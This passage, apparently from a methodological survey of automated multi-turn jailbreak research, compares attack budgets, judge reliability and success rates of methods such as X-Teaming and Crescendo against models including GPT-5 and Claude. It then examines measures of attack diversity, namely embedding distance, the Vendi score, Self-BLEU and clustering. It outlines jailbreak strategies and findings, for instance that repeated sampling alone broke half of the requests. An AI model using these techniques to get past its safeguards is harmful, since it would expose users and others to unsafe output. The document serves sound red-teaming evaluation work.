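X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 points, while Crescendo's barely changed. Rahman and colleagues had reported a 46% success rate for Crescendo against GPT-4o, less than half of X-Teaming's. When both methods had the same tight budget, Crescendo succeeded more often against GPT-4o and both Llama models. X-Teaming still did better against GPT-5, the most resistant of the four models, which fits the idea that plans matter more when the obvious approach fails.

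The loss of 16 to 31 points is an estimate of what X-Teaming gains from its later plans and its longer search together, and it doesn't separate the two. ActorBreaker, which builds each conversation around an "actor" related to the test behaviour and restarts with a different actor after a failure, lost 20 to 36 points. Chain of Attack, which backtracks within one strategy, lost 12 to 35. An attacker that keeps one strategy but tries many times can evidently depend on its budget just as much.

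Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the attack budget can reverse a ranking of methods. Against Vicuna, a method that rewrites its prompts led a fixed fictional template by 32 points when the rewriting method could collect 25 replies and the template only one. When each could collect five, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. The team also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

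#### Repetition with no strategy at all

Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack and asked for 100 replies to each. When the model answered each request once, their three judges found no successes. With 100 replies to choose from, a judge model that followed the published StrongREJECT scoring guide counted half of the requests as successful.

Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, and the target is a small model from 2023, so the figure would probably be lower for a current model. It is still a useful baseline, because an attacker with no plans, no persuasion and no feedback went from 0% to 50% by asking again. Anyone crediting a planner with a gain of that size should first subtract what repetition would have achieved.

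The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how the chance of success is spread across behaviours, even when the average success rate of a single attempt is the same. If every behaviour has a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 65% of them. If attempts always succeed on one behaviour in ten and never on the others, ten attempts at each will still succeed on only 10%. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised a model's sampling temperature, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat, but the chances for individual prompts became much more spread out.

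In X-Teaming, Rahman and colleagues set the target's temperature to 0, so the same message should nearly always get the same reply. Resending a failed message therefore gains almost nothing, and nearly all the variation has to come from the attacker. Products often run at higher temperatures, where resending the same message is more likely to work.

#### One message against several

Comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks have the same problem. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn conversations and 35% for single messages, and attributes the gain to the attacker's ability to adapt and to defences weakening in longer conversations. Both explanations may be true, but five independent messages, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real messages aren't independent, so five separate attempts would do somewhat worse,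 and only an experiment could show how much of the gap between 35% and 86% they would close.

Other studies have tried to compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks more fairly. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gave each multi-turn method one attempt per behaviour, with at most five turns, and adjusted the single-turn methods to make roughly the same number of calls to the target. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), researchers trained an attacker against an AI agent, either with up to three turns or with one turn and a larger allowance of text. On the hardest tasks, success during training peaked at 77.4% with three turns and 73.1% with one. The single-turn attacker's prompts ended up only about 70 tokens long, even though it had room for far longer ones. The four-point gap is much smaller than the 51-point gap in *AutoAdv*, though the targets, tasks and attackers all differ.

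### What the other planners add

AutoRedTeamer provides some evidence that more attempts of the same kind eventually add little. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Zhou and colleagues found that PAIR and TAP both succeeded on 60% of HarmBench behaviours, although TAP made 762 model calls per test case and PAIR made 26. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TAP succeeded on 5% with 723 calls and PAIR on 4% with 25. AutoRedTeamer, which chooses from a library of different methods, succeeded on 82% against Llama with 14 calls and 28% against Claude with 12, after a further 82 calls to set up.

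The advantage is large, but variety is only one possible cause, because AutoRedTeamer also records which combinations worked and reuses them. Against GPT-4o, its success rate was 69%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own strategy library, reached 76% after 60,000 preparatory calls.

An ablation of AutoRedTeamer's attack library comes closer to testing the effect of adding plans. AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 75% of behaviours with only the human-designed attacks, 78% with only the attacks its own agent had proposed, and 82% with both. The last figure is from the paper's table and matches the main result for Llama-3.1-70B, but the paper's text gives it as 86%.

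The disagreement is four points, as large as the gain from adding the human attacks to the agent's own. Either way, the second library added a modest amount to the first. The two sets probably break many of the same behaviours. This could happen if the agent's proposals, which are drawn from the same research literature, use much the same ideas as the human attacks. A success rate can't show whether they do, because it measures only how many behaviours were broken, not how they were broken.

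PLAGUE plans its attacks under a small budget of six messages per run. *PLAGUE* reports success rates of 81.4% against OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% against Claude Opus 4.1, both 2025 models, and claims improvements of more than 30% over other methods that use a similar or smaller number of queries. With only six messages per run, a long search can't explain these rates. The improvement could come from the planning, the strategy library or the way the system manages the conversation, and an overall success rate doesn't separate their effects.

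#### Strategies against programs

The ablation of AutoRISE is more informative about strategies than the others because Gautam and colleagues define success as the share of attempts that work. Making more attempts doesn't raise this share, so a higher figure means better attacks. X-Teaming, by contrast, counts a behaviour as broken if any attempt works.

The team ran three versions of the coding agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. All three started from the same nine techniques and had the same time per cycle. The first agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add new written strategies to a library, and the third could rewrite the whole program. Over the last 13 cycles, the average success rates were 46%, 64% and 79%.

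New strategies therefore seem to add about 18 points over adjusting the old ones. But the agent in the second version gained most from one rewrite of the general instructions to the model that words the attacks, which added guidance about the target. Each of its seven new strategies raised the novelty score for only one or two cycles before the attacks became too similar to recent ones again.

The third agent wrote eight new prompt-building functions, each combining two or more of the original techniques, and added rules that chose methods by harm category. It beat the library version by an average of 15 points, but in their best cycles the two were almost equal, at 85% and 83%. The ablation included only one run of each version against one target, and an agent that makes a lucky early edit keeps it for the rest of the run. The order of the three versions is plausible, but the size of the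 gaps could easily change in a second run.

### The judge as a source of error

Every extra plan gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose a judge mistakes one failed conversation in a hundred for a success. Against a target that never complies, an attacker with ten plans would show a success rate of about 10%, and an attacker with 40 plans would show about 33%. Some of the rise in success rate in any plan ablation could come from these false positives.

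X-Teaming's reported success rates would probably be lower if HarmBench's classifier or Llama Guard 3 had judged the attacks instead of GPT-4o. On average, GPT-4o agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time and with Llama Guard 3 69.09% of the time. HarmBench's classifier agrees with people about 93% of the time. When GPT-4o was also the target, it judged 94.3% of attacks successful. If the average agreement holds for that target, and if the comparison used one verdict per behaviour, GPT-4o and HarmBench's classifier disagreed on 15.5% of behaviours. GPT-4o called only 5.7% of attacks failures, so most of the disagreements must be attacks that it counted as successes and the classifier didn't. The classifier's success rate would be between about 79% and 90%. The same calculation for Llama Guard 3 gives between 63% and 75%.

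Zhang and colleagues measured this directly by counting a success only when three judges agreed. Under the generous budget, X-Teaming's rate fell from 87.9% to 72.6% against GPT-4o and from 56.6% to 37.7% against GPT-5. Other methods' rates fell far more. Foot-in-the-Door, which comes with a permissive yes-or-no judge, fell from 86.8% to 17.6% against GPT-4o. With the tight budget and all three judges, X-Teaming came second to Crescendo on three of the four targets and first on GPT-5, by 25.2% to 18.3%.

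Success rates can differ even more between judges. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, and the StrongREJECT-based judge counted 2.7%. Of the 50 selected Vicuna replies the team read, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

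The StrongREJECT scoring guide is also unreliable. Gautam and colleagues had their panel of three judge models use it, then compared the verdicts with human labels on 1,100 replies. On average across three datasets, only 66.5% of the panel's "successes" were real, because the guide led the judges to count replies that discussed a harmful topic without helping anyone do harm. A rewritten guide raised this to 91.3% but missed slightly more real successes. PLAGUE's success rates are also based on StrongREJECT, so they may be too high, though the size of the error could differ with another judge model.

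### How far the 2025 rates still hold

Attack success rates on the better-defended models are no longer above 90%. Zhang and colleagues tested X-Teaming, Crescendo and a combination called CrescendoX against 21 models, with a controlled budget and X-Teaming's style of judge. CrescendoX uses Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's optimiser and flow rules. The table shows some of their results, as the percentage of behaviours broken.

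| Target | X-Teaming | Crescendo | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 78.6 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8 | 57.9 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.3 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 25.2 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 | 30.8 | 24.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 18.2 |

Some of the decline comes from differences in the tests rather than changes in the models. Rahman and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85.5% of behaviours on Llama-3-8B, while Zhang and colleagues' version of X-Teaming succeeded on 47.8% on the same, unchanged model. Better safety training may therefore not explain all of Claude's drop from 96.2% on version 3.7 to 3.1% on Sonnet 4.5. The attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used the larger budget of 50 plans.

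But the models do seem to have improved. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, under the same conditions, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 81.8% on GPT-4o to 32.7% on GPT-5, and Crescendo's fell by a similar amount. Part of the drop may come from filters that the company runs around its model, whose effect the tests can't separate from the model's own. Success rates against open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 remain high.

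X-Teaming succeeded on five of the 159 behaviours against one Claude model and on one against the other, while Crescendo, which uses one fixed strategy, succeeded on 49 and 34. Varied plans evidently don't guarantee finding a weakness, even where one exists. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the newer Claude models recognise something in the messages X-Teaming's attacker model writes, whatever the plan. In that case, more plans would add little.

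AutoRISE reports a similar result from a different kind of test. Gautam and colleagues collected 200 successful prompts from the run against better-protected models and sent each one unchanged to target models. The success rate was 12.2% on GPT-5.4, which was in that run, and 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which was not. Prompts from the run against weaker models succeeded 3.0% of the time on both. An attacker that adapts to each reply would probably do better than these fixed prompts.

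When the team resent successful prompts, about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. The overall success rates stayed within about two points between runs, but the set of prompts that worked kept changing. A list of successful attacks against a current model therefore includes some lucky attempts, so the number of different attacks on it reflects luck as well as variety. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and the figures above may not hold for them.

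## Measuring variety by the distance between embeddings

A person can judge how varied ten attack plans are by reading them and sorting them by method, but can't do the same for ten thousand messages. Researchers usually have an encoder model turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how far apart the embeddings are. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but the distance between two attacks can come from their subject, wording or an invented character as easily as from their method.

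### From texts to distances

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the text's embedding. MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder common in this field, outputs 384 numbers. Developers train such encoders so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings of "What's this week's discount code?" and "Which voucher works at the moment?" should be close together, although the two questions share no words. The embedding of a question about mending an umbrella should be further away.

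We can picture each list as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

In an example with two numbers instead of 384, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing that by the product of the lengths, 25, gives a similarity of 0.96. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, here 0.04. Arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1. Arrows more than a right angle apart have a distance above 1, but this is uncommon between ordinary texts.

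The mean pairwise distance of a set is the average cosine distance over all its pairs. A set of *n* texts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so

mean pairwise distance = 2 ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)) × the sum of [1 − cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)] over all pairs *i* < *j*

One measure of variety is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of every pair of texts. For ten plans, this is an average over 45 pairs. The result is 0 if all the texts have the same embedding and 1 if every pair is unrelated. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 21 ways of turning a set of embeddings into a diversity score and found that this one was the most widely used.

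### X-Teaming's plans and messages

Rahman and colleagues used mean pairwise distance to support their claim that X-Teaming's attacks are varied. They embedded ten plans for each test behaviour with MiniLMv2 and compared the personas, contexts and approaches. The mean distance was 0.702, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack, an earlier multi-turn method that later papers call ActorBreaker.

They then measured how varied the attacker's messages were. For each of 40 randomly chosen behaviours, they took three random messages from successful attacks and compared them in the same way. X-Teaming scored 0.466 and ActorAttack 0.288. The paper describes these results as improvements of 153% in plan diversity and 62% in attack diversity, though a distance that is 153% larger doesn't imply 153% more strategies.

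The plan comparison is flawed because it embeds a different kind of text for each system. ActorAttack's plans are built around an "actor" connected to the test behaviour and have no persona, context and approach to embed, so the X-Teaming paper used pairs of actors and relationships from ActorAttack's published data. For the umbrella shop, an X-Teaming text might describe a wedding planner who needs forty white umbrellas by Saturday and wants to compare promotions. An ActorAttack text might be "the marketing manager, who sets the discount code". Every ActorAttack text would have to relate its actor to the same code, and this repetition should make the embeddings more similar. Details such as the wedding, the Saturday deadline and the forty umbrellas make X-Teaming's embeddings less similar. Some of the gap between 0.702 and 0.278 would probably remain even if both systems used the same ten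 methods.

X-Teaming's planner has instructions to vary the embedded fields, so the score partly measures how well the planner follows instructions. The score leaves out the turn-by-turn outline, which guides what the attacker asks. A plan with a wedding planner and a plan with a retired sailor could therefore score as very different even if both characters ask the shop the same four questions in the same order.

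The message comparison is fairer because both sides consist of messages sent to a target, and its gap is much smaller, at 0.18 instead of 0.42. The comparison uses three pairs per behaviour, or 120 pairs for each method. Only behaviours with at least three successful messages can supply these pairs, so the sample may lean towards behaviours that are easier to elicit.

X-Teaming's distance score falls from 0.702 for its plans to 0.466 for its messages, while ActorAttack's hardly changes. This fits what Zhang and colleagues saw in *MT-JailBench*, where X-Teaming's conversations lost most of their extra variety after the opening. But plans and messages are different kinds of text, so the fall isn't a clean measure of how much variety the attacker loses.

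#### Which ten plans

X-Teaming's planner writes 50 plans per behaviour, and the measurement used ten, which Rahman and colleagues describe as random. They also use the word "random" for the ten plans in a heatmap of distances between plans for a single behaviour, where the average distance is 0.82. The project page for *𝕏-Teaming* has a heatmap with the same average, but with a note that its ten plans were the most dissimilar of the 50.

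The two descriptions of the heatmap conflict. The project page's description is more specific, so 0.82 is probably not a typical score. The project page has no such note about the 0.702, which may well come from random plans, as the paper's method section describes.

If the 0.702 came from the most dissimilar plans, it could overstate the variety by a lot. Suppose 40 of the 50 plans for the discount code use nearly the same method and are 0.2 apart, while the other ten are 0.8 from one another and from everything else. Ten random plans would have a mean distance of about 0.42, and the ten most dissimilar plans would have a mean of 0.80. If all 50 plans were equally far apart, choosing the most dissimilar ones would change nothing. Selection therefore raises the score most when the planner repeats itself, which is the problem the measurement is meant to detect.

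Selected plans would also be the wrong ones to measure, because the published algorithm randomly picks the ten plans it runs. A fair comparison would need to select from ActorAttack's data in the same way.

### What the average hides

The mean distance can be misleading even when the plans are chosen properly. Suppose the planner writes ten plans for the discount code, but they are just five copies each of two unrelated strategies. Copies are at distance 0, and plans with different strategies are at distance 1. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are copies and 25 are not, so the mean is 25/45, or 0.56.

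Suppose the planner instead writes ten different plans, with every pair at distance 0.5. The mean pairwise distance is then 0.50, so this measure ranks the two copied strategies above the ten different plans.

The Vendi score ranks these sets in the opposite order. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022) as an effective number, an idea from ecology. A set with a Vendi score of 4 is as diverse as four completely dissimilar items, however many items it contains. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) contrasts this with mean pairwise dissimilarity, which stays within a fixed interval such as 0 to 1. The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all the items are the same, to the number of items, when all are completely different.

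The calculation starts from a table *K* of the similarity between every two items, with 1s on the diagonal. As *VendiRL* (2025) explains, dividing the table by *n* makes its eigenvalues add up to 1. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise a table's structure: here, a few large ones mean that the items fall into a few tight groups, and many similar ones mean that the items are spread out. If the eigenvalues of *K*/*n* are λ₁ to λₙ, then

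Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

where an eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing to the sum. The part inside the exponential is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when the eigenvalues are all equal.

For the two copied strategies, *K*/10 has two 5 × 5 blocks in which every entry is 0.1, and zeros everywhere else. The rows of a block are identical and each adds up to 0.5, so the block has one eigenvalue of 0.5 and four of 0. *K*/10 therefore has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and eight of 0. The entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = ln 2, so the Vendi score is 2.

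For the ten different plans, every similarity off the diagonal is 0.5, so *K*/10 has 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere. Each row adds up to 0.1 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.55, which is one of the eigenvalues. The other nine are equal and must add up to 0.45, so each is 0.05. The entropy is −0.55 × ln 0.55 − 9 × 0.05 × ln 0.05 = 0.329 + 1.348 = 1.677. The Vendi score is *e* to the power 1.677, or about 5.3.

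The table lists these two sets and four more. Its last column gives the near-duplicate rate, which is the share of plans with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more to at least one other plan.

| Ten plans | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Near-duplicate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated strategies, five copies of each | 0.56 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Three unrelated strategies, copied 4, 3 and 3 times | 0.73 | 3.0 | 100% |
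| All different, every pair 0.5 apart | 0.50 | 5.3 | 0% |
| All different, every pair 0.702 apart | 0.70 | 7.7 | 0% |
| All different, every pair 0.278 apart | 0.28 | 3.0 | 0% |
| All different, every pair 0.16 apart | 0.16 | 2.1 | 0% |

Ten evenly spread plans with X-Teaming's average distance of 0.702 would have a Vendi score of 7.7. But three strategies with a few copies of each would have an even higher average distance and a Vendi score of only 3.0. Ten evenly spread texts with ActorAttack's average of 0.278 would also score 3.0. The two methods could therefore have very different effective numbers of strategies, or nearly the same number, and still produce the published averages. X-Teaming's planner sees its earlier plans and is unlikely to write exact copies, so its true score is probably well above 3. The individual distances would show how large the difference is.

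One weakness of the Vendi score is that it grows with the size of the set. If every pair of plans is 0.5 apart, the mean distance is 0.5 for both ten plans and fifty, but the Vendi score rises from 5.3 to 13.5. Vendi scores should therefore only be compared between sets of the same size, a limit that doesn't apply to mean distance.

The Vendi score can't correct a poor measure of similarity. *The Vendi Score* notes that the score rises when items differ in more attributes. Some of those attributes can be irrelevant to the attack method. If the encoder places a wedding planner persona and a retired sailor persona far apart, the score will count them as nearly two strategies, even though they ask the same questions.

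A near-duplicate rate is easier to interpret than either score, and it reveals copies that don't show up in the mean. The novelty term in AutoRISE's score is a version of this rate. However, the rate depends on a chosen threshold, and when similarities are close to that threshold, a small change can move the rate from one extreme to the other. In the last row of the table, every pair has a similarity of 0.84, so no plan counts as a duplicate, even though the set is equivalent to only about two distinct plans.

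These differences matter more when a score is used as a training target, because an attacker model could get a high mean distance by alternating between two templates whose embeddings are far apart.

### Testing the measures on sets of known diversity

Su and colleagues tested diversity measures on sets whose diversity they already knew. They split diversity into three parts, following a scheme from outside language research. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. In the umbrella shop example, variety would be the number of methods for getting the discount code. A set of fifty plans would have poor balance if 46 of them used the returning-customer method. Five versions of "ask about past promotions" would have low disparity.

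For each part, the team built five data sets of 10,000 items each, increasing only that part from one set to the next. The five variety sets, for example, had 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 categories. A good measure should rank the five sets in the right order. The team ran the test on simulated points and again on sentences from English Wikipedia, using the article's topic as the category.

Mean pairwise distance did well on the simulated points, though it sometimes got the order wrong for variety and balance. On the Wikipedia sentences, its average correlation with the right order fell to about half. The Vendi score did better on all three parts in both tests, with an average correlation of 0.77 on Wikipedia. The best measure there was Graph Entropy, at 0.88. It belongs to a family of measures that link the embeddings into a network and then describe the network's structure. Su and colleagues recommend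 against using mean pairwise distance at all.

The mean distance between attacks is a poor guide to the number of strategies they use. Suppose a large set of attacks is divided equally among *k* unrelated strategies, with distance 0 within a strategy and 1 between strategies. Two attacks picked at random share a strategy with probability 1/*k*, so the mean distance is about 1 − 1/*k*. Going from ten strategies to fifty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98, a difference that noise in the embeddings could easily hide. The Vendi score would rise from 10 to 50 for the same change.

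The benchmark uses single sentences, while an attack plan is a paragraph and a multi-turn attack is a whole conversation. Its sets are a thousand times larger than X-Teaming's ten plans, and its categories are subjects rather than methods. Its labels are also noisy. One of the researchers checked 750 of the sentences and found that about 18% weren't about their labeled topic. The measures could rank differently on attacks, but the recommendation against the mean probably holds, because the saturation in the calculation above doesn't depend on the kind of text.

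#### The choice of encoder

The results also depended on the encoder. On the Wikipedia sentences, mean pairwise distance measured both variety and balance poorly with MiniLM, but reasonably well with a larger encoder, Qwen3. With another, E5, it measured balance well but variety poorly. With an encoder trained to recognise writing style, none of the measures could detect differences in meaning. Su and colleagues advise researchers to check that their encoder responds to the kind of diversity they want to measure.

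An encoder that captures meaning well may still be the wrong choice for red teaming, because some attack methods change the form of a request. RainbowPlus, a system that rewrites harmful requests in many styles, includes misspelling among them. A misspelled request means the same as a correctly spelled one, so an encoder that works as intended should place them close together, although a developer would want to know about both weaknesses. Heavy disguise could have the opposite effect. If the attacker puts one request into five different codes, the encoder may be unable to capture the meaning of any of them and could place them far apart.

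A distance of 0.7 from one encoder can't be compared with a distance of 0.7 from another. Even with a single encoder, distances can give a different result from a count of the techniques used, as they do in *AutoPI*. The length of an attack can also affect the distances.

### Counting shared words

A much simpler approach is to count the words that two texts share. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the words or short phrases in one text also occur in another. Self-BLEU uses BLEU to compare the texts in a set with one another, so a high value means that they repeat the same words.

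*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personas help an automated red-teaming system find more varied attacks. It measured diversity as one minus Self-BLEU, based on single words. The method builds on RainbowPlus, which repeatedly rewrites an initial set of harmful requests, called seed prompts, by risk category and attack style. Persona Teaming has a language model rewrite each prompt as a particular person might, either an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user. The system can use one fixed persona or generate a new one to suit each prompt.

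"Which discount code works this week?" and "Which umbrella code works this week?" share five of their six words, so a simplified version of the formula gives them a diversity of about 0.17. "What's this week's discount code?" and "Which voucher works at the moment?" share no words and have a diversity of 1, although they ask for the same thing. Swapping in a few synonyms can move the score from one extreme to the other, but it would hardly change the embeddings from a good encoder.

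Self-BLEU is good at detecting templates. If an attacker puts the same long introduction before every request, the shared words increase the measured overlap, even when the requests cover many subjects and their embeddings are far apart. Self-BLEU also needs no encoder, so anyone can reproduce the score exactly. But Su and colleagues point out that measures of this kind capture only surface variation. Such measures also miss some repetition, such as the word "invisible" in most of the questions from the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained, because one repeated word adds little to the overlap if the rest of each question is different.

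### Distances between changes

Deng and colleagues added two measures of their own, which embed the change that made an attack work instead of the attack itself. Both use MiniLM-L6-v2. To calculate the nearest-failure distance, the researchers take each successful prompt, find the unsuccessful prompt closest to it, and subtract one embedding from the other:

change = embedding of the successful prompt − embedding of the nearest unsuccessful prompt

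The score is the average straight-line distance between all pairs of changes. Because the two prompts are nearly the same, the difference between their embeddings should represent whatever made the target give an unsafe reply. The seed distance works the same way but subtracts the embedding of the seed prompt that the successful prompt came from.

The team tested nine versions of the system, each of which produced 2,000 prompts. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and also served as the target and the judge. Adding personas to RainbowPlus raised the share of successful prompts from 11% to between 13% and 28%, depending on the version. The table gives the diversity scores for RainbowPlus and the six versions that added personas to it.

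| Version | Word diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) | Nearest-failure distance | Seed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| + fixed expert persona A | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1.66 |
| + fixed expert persona B | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| + fixed user persona A | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.85 |
| + fixed user persona B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| + generated expert personas | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.72 |
| + generated user personas | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

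Whether a fixed persona makes the attacks more varied depends on the measure. With expert persona B or user persona B, the prompts share more words than without a persona, but both embedding distances are slightly larger. A fixed persona probably adds the same vocabulary to every prompt, which lowers word diversity even if the prompts change in different ways. The generated user personas produce more varied attacks than RainbowPlus alone on all three measures.

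Deng and colleagues conclude that personas raise the success rate while maintaining diversity. That is a fair summary, but the diversity results can't support much more, because most of the differences in nearest-failure distance between these seven versions are smaller than the reported spreads of 0.15 to 0.19.

The distances between changes are straight-line distances, so they depend on the size of the changes as well as their direction. If every successful prompt were twice as far from its nearest failure, in the same direction, the score would double even though the changes would be no more varied. Having fewer failures to compare with could increase the distance from a success to its nearest failure, so an attacker that succeeds more often could get a higher diversity score for that reason alone.

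The seed distance has a more serious fault. Suppose the attacker starts from two unrelated seeds, one about the discount code and one about staff rotas, and sends the same message in both cases. The messages cancel out when we compare the two changes, leaving only the distance between the seeds. MiniLM-L6-v2 normally scales its embeddings to length 1, which makes that distance √2, or about 1.41, so two identical attacks would look very different. If the two messages and the two seeds were all unrelated, the distance would be 2. The scores in the table, from 1.65 to 1.85, lie between these values, and some of that distance probably comes from the variety of the seeds.

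*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) kept the same measures in an extended study with six target models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. To help keep the personas varied, the system replaces the current persona with a newly generated one when the two are rated equally suitable for a prompt. The team found that this stopped the system from settling on a single high-scoring persona in long runs.

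### Removing the goal from the text

Subtracting the seed is meant to remove an attack's subject and leave its method. Goal masking has the same aim, but the researcher edits the text before embedding it, replacing the words that name the goal with a neutral placeholder. "Ask how the shop announced its past discount codes" becomes "Ask how the shop announced its past [GOAL]", and a plan about sale dates becomes nearly the same sentence.

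A simple model shows how much the subject can distort the distances. Suppose an embedding combines a subject part, with weight *w*, and an unrelated method part, with weight 1 − *w*. If two attacks have methods at distance *d*, then

distance for the same subject = (1 − *w*) × *d*

distance for unrelated subjects = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *d*

If the subject has half the weight (*w* = 0.5), two attacks that use different methods, 0.8 apart, to get the discount code end up only 0.4 apart because they share a subject. Two attacks that use the same method, one on the discount code and one on staff rotas, end up 0.5 apart. The encoder would therefore show more variety in the second pair, which uses only one method. Perfect masking of the subject would give the right distances, 0.8 and 0.

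A set of attacks that covers many test behaviours can therefore look varied just because the behaviours differ. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by comparing plans only within a single behaviour. But the shared subject still lowers every distance, especially for texts that consist largely of the subject. In the model, two systems whose methods were all unrelated (*d* = 1) would score 0.702 and 0.278 if the subject had 30% of the weight in one system's texts and 72% in the other's. ActorAttack's short pairs, which relate an actor to the behaviour, could plausibly have the higher share. The model is too crude to show that this happened, but it shows that the subject alone could produce a gap of this size. Masking the goal in both sets of texts before embedding them would be an easy way to check.

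Masking the words that name the goal can leave some of the subject in place. Replacing "discount code", for example, leaves "promotions", "voucher" and "the shop". Many multi-turn attacks avoid naming the goal until late in the conversation, so an early message may contain nothing to mask. Someone also has to decide which words count as the goal, and a careless choice could remove part of the attack's method. If a plan works by treating the discount code as the answer to a crossword clue, masking the clue would remove that method.

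Masking also leaves the persona in place, so the wedding planner and the retired sailor would still be far apart. That distance should count as variety only if the persona changes how the target responds, for example if the chatbot gives the code to a wedding planner but not to a sailor. The embeddings can't show whether it does, because the target's replies are not part of the encoder's input.

Researchers can test an encoder before relying on it by writing a text for each combination of five known attack methods and five harmless goals, 25 in all. Fifty pairs of these texts share a method but not a goal, and another fifty share a goal but not a method. If the pairs with the same method are clearly closer together, the distances reflect method at least in part. If the pairs with the same goal are closer, the encoder is mostly responding to the subject, and replacing the mean distance with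 the Vendi score won't fix that.

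## Grouping attacks into clusters

A Vendi score of 5 shows a developer roughly how varied a set of attacks is, but not what the five kinds of attack are. Clustering algorithms sort attacks into groups whose embeddings lie close together, so that someone can name each group after reading a few of its attacks. Papers often report how many groups they found, but this is not a reliable count of weaknesses, because it also depends on the algorithm's settings, the number of attacks and the text that went into the encoder.

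### From embeddings to named groups

Suppose a red team has 100 successful conversations with the umbrella shop's assistant. An encoder turns each conversation into an embedding. The team may then shrink each embedding from several hundred numbers to ten or even two, which makes the embeddings easier to plot and often easier to cluster. A clustering algorithm then groups the conversations. Someone reads a sample from each group, names the group (for example, "asks about past promotions") and counts its members.

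UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is the usual tool for reducing the number of dimensions in embeddings. It links each text to its nearest neighbours, then searches for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps linked texts close together. Its main setting is the number of neighbours. With five, the arrangement depends mostly on small local groups, while with fifty it keeps more of the overall layout and usually has fewer, larger separate groups of points.

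#### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for regions where attacks are densely packed. It starts with a high density threshold and gradually lowers it, so that regions above the threshold appear, grow and merge. The regions that stay separate over a wide range of thresholds become clusters, and any attack outside them counts as noise.

The user doesn't choose the number of clusters, but three settings affect it. The minimum cluster size is the smallest number of attacks that can form a cluster. The minimum samples setting is the number of neighbours used to estimate density, and a higher value usually means more noise and fewer clusters. An optional distance threshold stops the algorithm from splitting groups that are very close together.

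Suppose the attacker asks about past promotions in 40 of the 100 conversations, poses as a member of staff in 30, uses a crossword clue in 20, and uses a different method in each of the other ten. If each repeated method forms its own dense group, a minimum cluster size of 15 gives three clusters and ten noise points. A minimum of 25 gives two clusters and 30 noise points, because the crossword conversations are now counted as noise even though the trick worked 20 times.

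The meaning of a distance threshold depends on the type of distance. For embeddings of length 1, a straight-line distance *d* corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − *d*²/2. A threshold of 0.25 therefore means a similarity of 0.97 for straight-line distance but 0.75 for cosine distance.

#### Ward clustering

Ward clustering starts with each attack in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters until it reaches a number the user has chosen. At each step, it makes the merger with the lowest cost:

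cost = (*n*ₐ × *n*ᵦ) ÷ (*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ) × (distance between the two centres)²

Here *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of attacks in the two clusters. Suppose five attacks lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 5, 6 and 20. The algorithm first joins 0 with 1 and 5 with 6, because each merger adds only 0.5 to the total squared distance between attacks and their cluster centres. This leaves three clusters, including the lone attack at 20. If the user asks for two clusters, the algorithm then joins the two pairs, because this adds 25, while joining the second pair to the lone attack would add about 140. The algorithm has no noise category, so it assigns every attack to a cluster.

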